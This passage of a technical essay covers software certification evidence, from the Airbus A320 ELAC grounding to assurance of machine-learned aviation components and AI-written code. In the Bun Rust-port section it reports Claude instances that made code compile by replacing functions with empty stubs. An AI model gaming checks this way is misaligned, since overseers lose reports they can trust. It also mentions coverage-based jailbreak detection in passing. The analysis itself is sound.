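On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its alert to airlines named one hardware version of the flight-control computer, ELAC B, running software standard L104. L104 was meant to protect against in-flight loss of control, and its withdrawal briefly grounded half of the world's A320-family fleet, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. Airlines had to go back to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the rule covers 2,007 aircraft in the United States, about 550 of which might need the change, at three hours' work each. Within days, fewer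 than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the change, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which a particle from space changes one bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or back. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners normally handle this by having several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one that is wrong. Software can add another layer of protection. On the A380's landing gear, which Daniels worked on, the developers kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. The official supporting document for DO-178C lists many such measures, including repeating calculations and checking that stored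 addresses are within range.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked this protection in software. He says this is a guess, and Airbus has published no technical account that would confirm it.

Nearly a year after the incident, the official position has hardly changed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install later ELAC versions that Airbus approves. It still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB has recorded a concern about the design of the ELAC software in equally cautious terms, and its investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026.

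So nobody outside the investigation can say whether the code met its requirements. Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer complied with Airbus's specifications and that the function in question depended on software for which Thales was not responsible, according to Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025). That statement is about the hardware, and it comes from a company with a reason to distance itself. If Daniels is right, the requirements most likely did not call for the new function to survive corrupted data.

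Coverage would have been little help in that case. Tests can reach every statement and condition while all the data stay intact. If L104 had contained code to compare three copies and repair a bad one, the coverage tool would have shown that the repair never ran until someone corrupted a copy on purpose. If that code was missing, the tool could not have detected its absence.

In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion from November 2025, one safety specialist was astonished that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The older version, L103+, had years of service behind it, but L104 had very little, so the A320 family's long safety record provided almost no evidence about the new version.

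### Control systems in industry

Four well-documented incidents cannot show how often requirements are to blame, because investigators write at length only about unusual events. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tried to measure this in *Out of Control* (1995, revised 2003), which assigned each of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems to the phase of the system's life in which the main cause arose.

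| Phase of the primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The 44 percent share for specification is close to the 47 percent of causes that engineers in the FAA survey attributed to requirements. The agreement is encouraging, but people repeat the 44 percent with too much confidence. It comes from only 34 incidents, so the true share could easily lie anywhere between 30 and 60 percent even if the HSE had chosen them at random, which it had not. The systems were also of many kinds, including some with little or no software, and assigning each incident a single primary cause hides cases in which a poor specification and a poor modification both contributed.

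The HSE's practical conclusion is more reliable than its percentages. Most of the failures were not subtle, and the people responsible could have foreseen them by assessing the risks systematically throughout the system's life, from the first specification to the last modification. IEC 61508 is organised around that approach.

The incidents can't show whether IEC 61508 works, because the HSE first published its analysis of them before the standard existed. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar plants that do and don't use it, or of the same plants before and after adopting it. Graydon and Holloway doubt the evidence for standards, including IEC 61508 and DO-178C.

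Industrial plants could collect such evidence more easily than aviation could, at least at the lower integrity levels. At SIL 2, a safety function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 100 demands on average. About 300 consecutive demands without a failure would support that claim with 95 percent confidence. If 300 similar plants each called on the function once a year and reported the result honestly, one year without a failure would be enough. At SIL 3, the same plants would need ten such years. Any failures could come from worn valves and broken sensors as well as software, so someone would have to investigate each one. The larger obstacle is that the plants belong to different companies, which have no common duty to record successful demands or share their failures.

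### The missing evidence that standards work

A committee of the US National Academies reported in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), edited by Daniel Jackson, Martyn Thomas and Lynette Millett, that definitive evidence was rarely available for any of the techniques that standards require or recommend. It criticised standards for attending too much to process and too little to what the software does. It also repeated a criticism that the Common Criteria, a comparable standard for computer security, seemed to have had little effect on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities. The committee wanted developers to state explicitly which properties their system had and to supply evidence for them, and wanted much better records of software failures.

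Graydon and Holloway reached a similar view of the evidence after their 2014 workshop. They argue that certifying software because it follows a standard of unknown effectiveness is an unplanned experiment, since nobody decided in advance what data to collect. They describe several kinds of study, each with a weakness that another might make up for.

The most direct test would compare software built to different standards, or to different levels of one standard, by the number of safety-related defects found after it entered service. Workshop participant John McDermid proposed checking whether standards work better at higher integrity levels. If Level A software had no fewer dangerous defects per line than Level C software, the extra objectives would be hard to justify. But companies keep defect records private because they fear lawsuits and competitors, and they count defects differently.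 One may log every defect from the first day, while another logs only those found after unit testing.

Researchers could also test a condition that a standard needs in order to work, such as whether several assessors reach the same verdict from the same evidence. The 1999 complaints about inconsistent FAA offices suggest this is worth doing. Such a study could expose a problem, but agreement among the assessors would not prove that the standard makes software safer.

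Controlled experiments are the best way to establish cause, but they are the hardest studies to make realistic. Students are easy to recruit but differ from experienced avionics engineers, and few professionals would volunteer for long enough to build a full-scale system. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies lend employees to experiments, much as they already let employees review technical papers. They also suggest that a trusted broker collect defect records and remove the names before sharing them.

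The broker seems the most promising suggestion, because some of the data already exist. Every applicant under DO-178C has to disclose its open problems to the authority in the Software Accomplishment Summary, and authorities publish the directives they issue after problems in service. An authority could count problems by software level and by the phase in which the error arose without naming products. The counts still would not show what would have happened without the standard, but people could argue from them instead of from memory.

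In his slides *A Standard for Standards*, the late John Knight (2012) proposed that committees try out a standard in a "laboratory" and measure its effect before publishing the final text. He argued that standards come from human deliberation, which is probably not free of faults, and cited the long official clarification of DO-178B as proof. The third edition of IEC 61508-3 would have been a good candidate for such a trial, since it changes the rules on traceability and regression testing. Two teams could have made the same modification to the same controller, one under the old text and one under the draft, and compared the errors that remained. Voting is due to close in November 2026, which leaves little time to do this before publication.

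## Testing and approval of machine-learned components

The evidence so far concerns hand-written programs, but some proposed aircraft functions depend on a machine-learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the European regulator, lists visual landing, traffic detection and detecting runway debris among the uses under consideration.

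### Where the chain breaks

A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron does a small calculation on numbers from the layer before:

`total := w1 * x1 + w2 * x2 + b`
`if total > 0 then output := total else output := 0`

Real neurons have many more than two inputs. The numbers `w1` and `w2` are weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Training adjusts all of them a little at a time, without anyone choosing individual values, until the network's answers on a large set of labelled images are mostly right.

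Under DO-178C, a team can still write a high-level requirement for this component, such as "locate the runway in daylight from three miles out". It can't write low-level requirements in the usual sense, because no engineer can explain why weight number 40,000 should be 0.37. If the team declared the full list of weights to be the low-level requirements, the code would comply with them, but the team would still have to show that the weights satisfy the high-level requirement, and reading them doesn't help.

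Structural coverage fails for neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. A single image sends thousands of neurons through the same two lines of code, and some of their totals are positive while others are not. That image alone therefore gives full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC of the neuron calculation, and a network that mistook every lake for a runway would achieve the same coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, compared code coverage with a neuron-based measure on ten test inputs and concluded that code coverage was a much worse measure of how thoroughly a network had been tested.

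EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, keeps requirements-based assurance for the whole system but acknowledges that it needs significant changes for the learned parts. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group on AI, attributes the difficulty of assuring these parts to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for image-processing networks, which normally give the same output for the same image once training has stopped. They are hard to assure because nobody can derive that output from a requirement.

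### Coverage measures for neurons

Researchers tried to make structural coverage work for neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of statement coverage.

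Other, more detailed measures use the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data. In k-multisection coverage, the tester divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts how many neurons the tests push outside the range, into what *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls corner-case regions.

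Basic neuron coverage varies widely between experiments. In *DeepXplore*, the full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in the three networks tested. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 percent, and reports that networks still misbehaved on unusual inputs after that. The choice of threshold can account for a gap of this size. In a 2026 experiment described below, the same 5,000 inputs covered 97 percent of a network's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 37 percent at 0.75. An aviation authority could demand 100 percent statement coverage because people largely agree on what it means for a statement to run, but there is no similar agreement on when a neuron counts as covered.

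Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains that their sign-sign coverage requires tests to show that the first neuron can by itself switch the second on or off. The tester needs two inputs between which both neurons switch, while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays on or stays off.

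This resembles an independence pair but proves less. Suppose neuron Z adds the outputs of neurons U and V and switches on when the sum exceeds 3. In the first test, U is off and V gives 2, so Z is off. In the second, U gives 0.1 and V gives 5, so Z is on. U and Z switched while V stayed on, so the pair counts as evidence of U's effect. But Z would have switched on in the second test even if U had stayed off, because V's output alone exceeds 3. A condition in code is only true or false, so a test can hold it completely fixed, whereas the output of a neuron that stays on can still change by any amount.

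Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that reports all these measures, including the MC/DC version, and tried it on small image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for autonomous operation. Sign-sign coverage is hard to check on larger networks because every test must be compared with every other, and the work also grows with the square of the number of neurons. With 5,000 tests and 100,000 neurons, the check would take roughly 250 quadrillion steps.

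### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Studies of neuron coverage have mostly found that its link to test quality is weak or misleading. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is named for its result, where robustness means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing attack methods to raise neuron coverage while generating tests. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards particular classes. Gay and colleagues saw a similar effect on the avionics systems, where tests that a tool generated to reach MC/DC did worse than random ones.

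Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test on language models in *Antidote or Placebo*. They measured seven coverage criteria on models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The largest was a Llama model with 7 billion weights. They had to leave out sign-sign coverage because it required too much computation.

Any new input might raise coverage, a possibility that earlier work had often ignored. Researchers had shown that coverage rises when one adds adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong, and had taken this as a sign that coverage detects errors. To test for this, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One had small changes, such as "How" misspelled as "Htow", that did not change the model's answer. The other had similar changes, such as "medicwne"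 for "medicine", that made the answer wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the second set should raise it clearly more than the first.

Harmful changes raised coverage hardly more than harmless ones did. On the Llama-type models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless changes and 22.1 with harmful ones. Across all 33 combinations of criterion and model type, the average difference was about 0.3 points. The difference was statistically reliable in 16 of the 33, so the criteria are somewhat sensitive to errors, but far less than they are to novelty.

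Some results were better than the average. Neuron coverage with the highest threshold rose by 4.1 points for harmful changes on the Llama-type models and by 1.9 for harmless ones. A newer criterion, which estimates the share of the network's connections that show a causal effect, also rose more for errors than for harmless changes on every type of model. However, it never exceeded 4 percent, so it is unclear what level a tester should aim for.

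Neural coverage (NLC), one of the newer criteria, measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary together over the whole test set. Adding inputs that resemble the existing ones can reduce that variation, and in this experiment NLC fell every time Ren and colleagues added adversarial inputs. A variant called NLC+ avoids this by ignoring inputs that would reduce the score, but its result then depends on the order in which the tests run. Neither property is acceptable in a completion criterion, because two teams with identical tests should get the same score and adding a test should not lower it.

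Defenders of neuron coverage have three replies. The first is that it measures diversity, and Ren and colleagues largely agree. Test sets with a wider spread of inputs had higher coverage in 26 of 33 configurations, and sets with a better balance of categories did so in 30. The second is that it helps generate tests, but the gain was small. The paper reports it as 4.56 percent more adversarial inputs in one place and 3.35 percent in another. The third comes from *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), which found significant differences in coverage between ordinary queries and jailbreaks (queries written to get round a model's safety training). It used these differences to detect jailbreaks as they arrive and to decide which tests to run first.

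These replies support using neuron coverage to choose test inputs or raise alarms, but not to decide when to stop testing. A fair objection to the critics is that a misspelling that flips an answer is only one kind of failure. A runway detector's failure on wet concrete at dusk might show up more clearly in its neurons, and the experiments on text can't show whether it would. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and outsiders can make these measurements only on models whose internals are public.

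Even with a better measure, testers could not trace an inactive neuron to a purpose, because nobody gave it one. When a coverage tool finds an unexecuted line in the reverser controller, the team can find out why the line is there. The tester can search for an input that activates the neuron, but that means using coverage as a target. Coverage was useful on HETE-2 because gaps led engineers back to the specification, which gaps among neurons cannot do.

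### What regulators ask for instead

EASA uses learning assurance to replace the part of the assurance chain that fails for machine-learned components. Learning assurance is the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and handles inputs it was not trained on. The evidence mainly concerns data and measured behaviour, with very little about the network's structure.

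As part of approval, the developer must show that the data for a machine-learned component are correct, complete and representative of its operational design domain, the conditions in which it will work. The developer must define this domain before claiming that the data cover it.

Another part concerns generalisation, meaning performance on data the network has not seen. A measured error rate is only an estimate, so EASA has an objective on generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the true rate could be. A simple textbook version says that with n independent test images, the true error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

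measured rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

If a network's measured error rate on 10,000 images is 0.5 percent, its true error rate is at most about 1.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound is attractive because it requires no assumption about how the network works. It does assume that nobody used those images to train or tune the network, and that they come from the same mixture of conditions as the flights. The second assumption is hard to justify for an aircraft that may later fly to new airports.

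The developer must also show robustness in all foreseeable conditions. EASA concedes that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough, so an applicant can add safeguards outside the network. EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year project funded by the EU's research programme Horizon Europe, to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. It names Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis as the project's members.

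Because the methods are immature, EASA for now limits where learned components may be used. Under the 2024 guidance, it will at first accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only where no item in the learned part needs level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA also does not allow the level to be lowered for items inside the learned part. These rules exclude learned components from every function whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous on DO-178C's scale.

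EASA also grades AI by its authority, on a separate scale. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system cooperates with a person who can overrule it, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no human involvement. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if pilots believe it when it is wrong, so neither scale replaces the other.

### Covering the operational design domain

Of all these requirements, coverage of the operational design domain comes closest to a traditional rule for when testing is complete. EASA's anticipated means of compliance call for test data that cover the entire domain, but do not specify how complete that coverage must be. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also objects that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain.

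*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for checking that tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). The method divides each condition in the domain into bins, lists every combination of bins, removes those that cannot occur or cannot matter, and checks that at least one test falls into each remaining combination. Coverage must reach 100 percent. If it doesn't, the method lists the missing combinations, and the team runs new tests to fill them.

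A case study applied the method to VerticalCAS, a research system in which a neural network advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs include the difference in altitude (100 bins), the climb rate of each aircraft (32 bins each) and the seconds until the two are closest (60 bins). Those four alone give about 6.1 million combinations. Many can be excluded on physical grounds. For example, two aircraft that are 1,500 feet apart in altitude and seconds from passing can't collide. The whole method cut the space by about 60 percent while, according to the study, keeping every combination relevant to safety.

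The method depends heavily on the number of bins, which is a matter of judgement. Wide bins can leave a dangerous region untested between two test points, but narrowing them sharply increases the number of tests. The case study's adjusted figures use one bin instead of 32 for the intruder's climb rate. That would be a bold choice in a real application, though Stefani and colleagues say they meant to demonstrate the process, not defend the numbers. The method also can't handle conditions with no natural order, which need separate treatment.

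An alternative is to allocate tests in proportion to how often each combination occurs in service. This gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate for the same effort, but it leaves rare conditions almost untested, and some of those will be dangerous. EASA's wording leans towards completeness, which seems right for a safety argument.

Stefani and colleagues explain that a filled bin guarantees only that a test reached it. To find a fault, a test must reach the fault, the fault must cause an error, and the error must show in the output. On the display manager, masking hid many faults that tests had reached.

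In an earlier joint report, EASA and Collins Aerospace used a looser check. They divided the domain into a small grid of mission patterns and operating environments and judged by eye whether each cell had enough examples.

### What was in force by October 2026

No aviation authority has yet finished a detailed rule for learned components, and the industry standard on the subject is still a draft.

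| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (Levels 1 and 2) | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 (Levels 1 and 2) | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still to come |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI) | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
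| ED-324 / ARP6983, joint EUROCAE and SAE standard | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA's proposed rules respond to the EU's AI Act and set out general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second proposal will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation, and *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. Applicants today can use the concept paper as a guide to what EASA will ask, but have to agree the details with EASA case by case.

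EASA (2026) describes the proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, so there may be no labelled examples to check for completeness.

The joint standard has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE formed its committee in 2019, and the committee first reviewed whether existing aerospace standards suited machine learning, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The target has since moved back six months, to December 2026, and supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

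The FAA has taken a similar approach. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that both authorities intend to keep existing safety principles and are working out how to apply them to software that learns from data. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance distinguishes models whose weights stay fixed after approval from those that keep learning in service. All the methods in this section assume fixed weights.

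Outside aviation, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. ISO published PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, that December. A technical report sets no requirements, and ISO uses the PAS format for provisional documents. Neither document replaces IEC 61508 or ISO 26262.

### A runway detector from requirement to evidence

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system that outlines the runway on the pilot's display during an approach. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

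The pilot flies the aircraft and can ignore the outline, so this is Level 1 AI. The safety engineers judge that the pilot's other instruments would probably reveal an outline around the wrong strip of tarmac, so they rate this failure as major, which gives software level C. EASA could accept that. If the same network steered an automatic landing, the failure would be catastrophic, and EASA would not currently accept the application.

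The next step is a requirement that someone can test. The company settles on this one: in its operational design domain, the system must outline the correct runway in all but one in 1,000 images. The domain is an approach from 3 nautical miles to half a mile, in daylight or twilight, with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, to a paved runway. The company divides the domain into bins:

- distance, in five steps of half a mile
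- height of the sun, in four steps, the lowest of which is twilight
- direction of the sun relative to the camera, in four steps
- visibility, in three steps
- rain, as none, light or heavy
- surface, as asphalt or concrete

Multiplying these gives 1,440 combinations. The company ignores the sun's direction in twilight, arguing that it doesn't matter when the sun is below the horizon, and excludes heavy rain with the best visibility. That leaves 1,040. A reviewer could dispute the first cut, because the western sky stays bright for some time after sunset. Surface types have no natural order, so they would need separate treatment under Stefani and colleagues' method, which here could mean running the whole analysis once for each surface.

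The team then collects images, splits them so that no runway appears in both the training and the test data, and trains the network. An independent group checks the data and the results.

Testing one image for each combination, 1,040 in all, completes the coverage of the domain but provides little evidence that the network meets the requirement. If the network fails on one image in five in some combination, a single test will miss the problem 80 percent of the time. By the formula that Butler and Finelli used for failure-free runs, claiming less than one error in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent images without an error. Claiming this separately for every combination would require about 3.1 million images. Successive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so each approach supplies at best one useful image for each of the five distance bins, and the company would need to film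 more than 600,000 approaches.

No company will do that. It will make the claim for the domain as a whole, test perhaps three images in each combination, and accept that it may miss a weak spot. A combination where the network fails one time in five would pass all three tests about half the time. The company can use more images for the combinations it thinks are hardest, such as low sun ahead of the aircraft on wet concrete, but the coverage figure doesn't show which those are.

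The company also adds a monitor, written in ordinary code, alongside the network. It compares the outline with the runway's position in the navigation database and blanks the display when they do not match. The monitor has low-level requirements, trace links and tests, and at Level C the team must account for every statement. The old completion rule therefore still applies to the monitor, and much of the safety argument will probably rest on it.

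| Evidence | Finished when | Who sets the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and other ordinary code | Every requirement has passing tests and the team has accounted for every statement | DO-178C |
| Coverage of the domain | Every remaining combination holds at least one test image | The company, through its choice of bins |
| Performance on unseen runways | Measured errors support the limit of one in 1,000 | The company, from the safety assessment |
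| Model installed on the aircraft's computer | Its outputs match those of the trained model closely enough | The company, through its tolerance |
| Behaviour in service | Never, as monitoring continues while the system flies | The company and EASA |

The company has to persuade EASA to accept each figure it sets, and two applicants with similar products could end up with different figures. DO-178C avoids most of that negotiation by fixing its objectives in advance.

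The table can't show the worst gap, which is a condition that nobody listed. Suppose the new airport has a taxiway parallel to the runway, equally wide and newly resurfaced. If parallel taxiways aren't a listed condition, no combination of bins includes them, and coverage is 100 percent without a single image of one. The missing engine-idle requirement was the same kind of gap. The monitor might catch a taxiway mistaken for the runway if the database is precise enough to distinguish two strips a couple of hundred metres apart.

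In-service monitoring is meant to find such cases. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, unexpected behaviour and data drift after the system enters service. Here, the company could record every approach on which the monitor blanked the display or a pilot reported a wrong outline. This works only if pilots notice and report the errors.

If the network produces a bad outline, the company can add images of parallel taxiways and train it again, but retraining can change every weight. When the reverser's altitude limit went from 10 feet to 8, the team used trace links to find which tests to repeat. No trace links connect the taxiway images to particular weights, so the company would have to repeat all the network's tests, including those on the 1,040 combinations that had nothing to do with taxiways.

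## Whether such criteria could govern high-stakes AI tasks

The runway detector has one fixed job, and its developer can at least list the conditions it will encounter. Companies now also give general AI systems whole tasks, such as writing a program, designing a part or operating someone's computer for a day. A completion criterion for these tasks needs the same parts as in DO-178C: a requirement, tests that trace to it, a structural check for what the tests missed, a verifier other than the author, and a fixed version to approve. How many of these parts exist depends on what the AI system delivers.

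| Part of the rule | AI writes code or tests that people certify | AI makes another checkable product, such as a proof or a design | AI acts over time in an open setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The same written requirements as before | The statement to prove, or the loads a part must bear | An instruction, plus many limits that nobody writes down |
| Traced test | Tests linked to requirements | A proof checker, a simulation or a test rig | Sample tasks that someone grades |
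| Structural check | Coverage of the code | A review of the proof's assumptions, or of features that serve no requirement | None in general use |
| Independent verifier | A person or qualified tool that did not write the code | The checker, and an engineer who reads the statement | Monitors and outside evaluators |
| Frozen version | The exact build | The proof file or drawing | The model's weights, but not the situations it meets |

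### AI-written code and tests in a certified project

None of DO-178C's objectives requires a human to write the code. A team could ask a language model for the reverser function, then review it, test it from the requirements and measure coverage as usual. The tool qualification rules allow this as long as someone checks the model's output. Without those checks, a model writing Level A code would need the strictest qualification, which it could hardly get because it has no low-level requirements to verify. Verification accounts for roughly half the cost of such software or more, so faster coding saves less than it might seem.

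Letting the same model write the tests is riskier. If it misreads "below 10 feet" as "10 feet or below", it will write `<= 10` in the code and expect permission at exactly 10 feet in the boundary test. The test will pass, coverage will be complete, and the trace link will point to the right requirement. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a set of interviews with practitioners, a telecoms engineer wants separate AI systems to generate the code and the guardrails around it, much as developers and testers should be different people. That would help, but even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same inputs, and two models trained on much the same text may share even more misreadings. A person who works out the expected result from the requirement is a stronger check.

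Traceability is the weakest part of current tools. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, found that systems using a language model to generate tests directly don't record which requirement each test came from. The nearest exception is CiRA, which extracts the conditional structure of a requirement ("if this, then that") and links each test to that structure. The survey recommends adding a processing step to produce, alongside the tests, an auditable table linking them to their requirements.

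Other researchers use language models to recover or check links between existing documents, which is laborious and error-prone by hand. *TraceLLM* (2026) studies how the choice of prompts and examples affects the result. *TVR* (2025) gives a model two automotive requirements, one from a stakeholder and one for the system, and asks whether the link between them is valid. One system requirement can serve several stakeholder requirements, so *TVR* asks only whether the system requirement covers the message or signal in the stakeholder requirement. By that standard, a requirement to permit the reverser below 100 feet might pass as a match for one that says 10 feet, because both concern the same altitude signal.

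Recovering links also makes it easy to attach a derived requirement to a loosely related one, a common practice in the 1999 survey. A model that has to find a parent requirement for every test will probably find one, even if the match is poor. The problem gets worse when the only requirement is a prompt. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) points out that informal prompts and tests do not share a vocabulary, so tracing one to the other requires matching them by meaning. Writing proper requirements before asking for the code would avoid most of these problems, but it would lose some of the convenience that makes people use language models.

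### What Bun's test suite established

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is uncertified, but it shows what a large existing test suite can contribute when an AI system writes the code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account also advertises the model.

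Claude first wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and a list of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. It then translated 1,448 files, with one instance writing each piece and two others looking for mistakes. Up to 64 instances ran at once. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. The instances had been told to make everything compile, and some did so by replacing troublesome functions with empty stubs, so Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions. The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

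Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could run against either version. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls tests like these a conformance suite. On one Linux system, about 60,600 tests made 1.39 million checks. Every test passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the new code, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

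The port still introduced 19 known regressions, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. An assertion in Zig always evaluates the expression inside it, while the Rust version that Claude chose deletes the expression from release builds. One deleted expression contained a call that the development server needed, so page reloading broke in some projects. Elsewhere the port kept a placeholder value of 64 for the size of a storage block, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit. A test near the intended limit would have found the mistake, but only if someone had written that limit down as a requirement.

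One test failed because the new version was better. The test treated a limit of the old implementation as a requirement, passing only if a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep caused an error. The Rust parser used less memory per level, so it could read the file.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be trusted to catch them in a million new lines. He is right that the suite could not show that Bun's behaviour was correct. Sumner lists 128 bugs that are present in the last Zig release and fixed in the Rust version. But the port only had to behave like the old program, and the old code served as a very detailed specification of that behaviour.

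The result is respectable by that standard. There was about one known regression per 41,000 lines, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June. Willison found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code. But the regression rate covers only the first eight weeks, before the general release. Sumner reports how many checks passed but not what share of the new code they ran, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 780,000 lines went untested.

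The reviewers were also only partly independent. They saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and they caught real errors, including memory that the program would have freed twice. But they were instances of the same model as the writer, so they might also miss code that looks right but behaves differently.

The method suits programs that already have a thorough test suite. Willison reports that Andreas Kling began a similar AI-assisted port of the Ladybird browser with its JavaScript engine, whose front-end parts were fairly self-contained and already had extensive tests.

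### Tests that nobody traced to a requirement

Most programming tasks have no old program to copy, only a description and some tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks from open-source projects, was for a time the standard measure of how well AI systems program. The model is given the code and a description of a bug, and its fix counts if it passes hidden tests. The developers who fixed the original bug wrote those tests to check their own change and did not derive them from the description.

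OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description did not mention, so many correct fixes failed.
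- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify. One original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

A DO-178C reviewer tracing these tests back to the description would have found no requirement behind those with either of the two common faults. The headline figure of 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 tasks examined, so it represents about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI examined only tasks that its model tended to fail, a selection that helps find tests that are too strict but would tend to miss tests that are too weak.

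Weak tests matter more for safety because they accept bad work. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers judged that the tests for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Automated reviewers put the figure at 4.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken in some way and withdrew its recommendation.

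The first audit also found that every model it probed had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. On one task, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description left out. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, recalled from the project's release notes that a later version introduced it. Passing that task is evidence of memory, just as a correct answer on a training image is weak evidence that a runway detector works.

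### Proofs, designs and the size of the search

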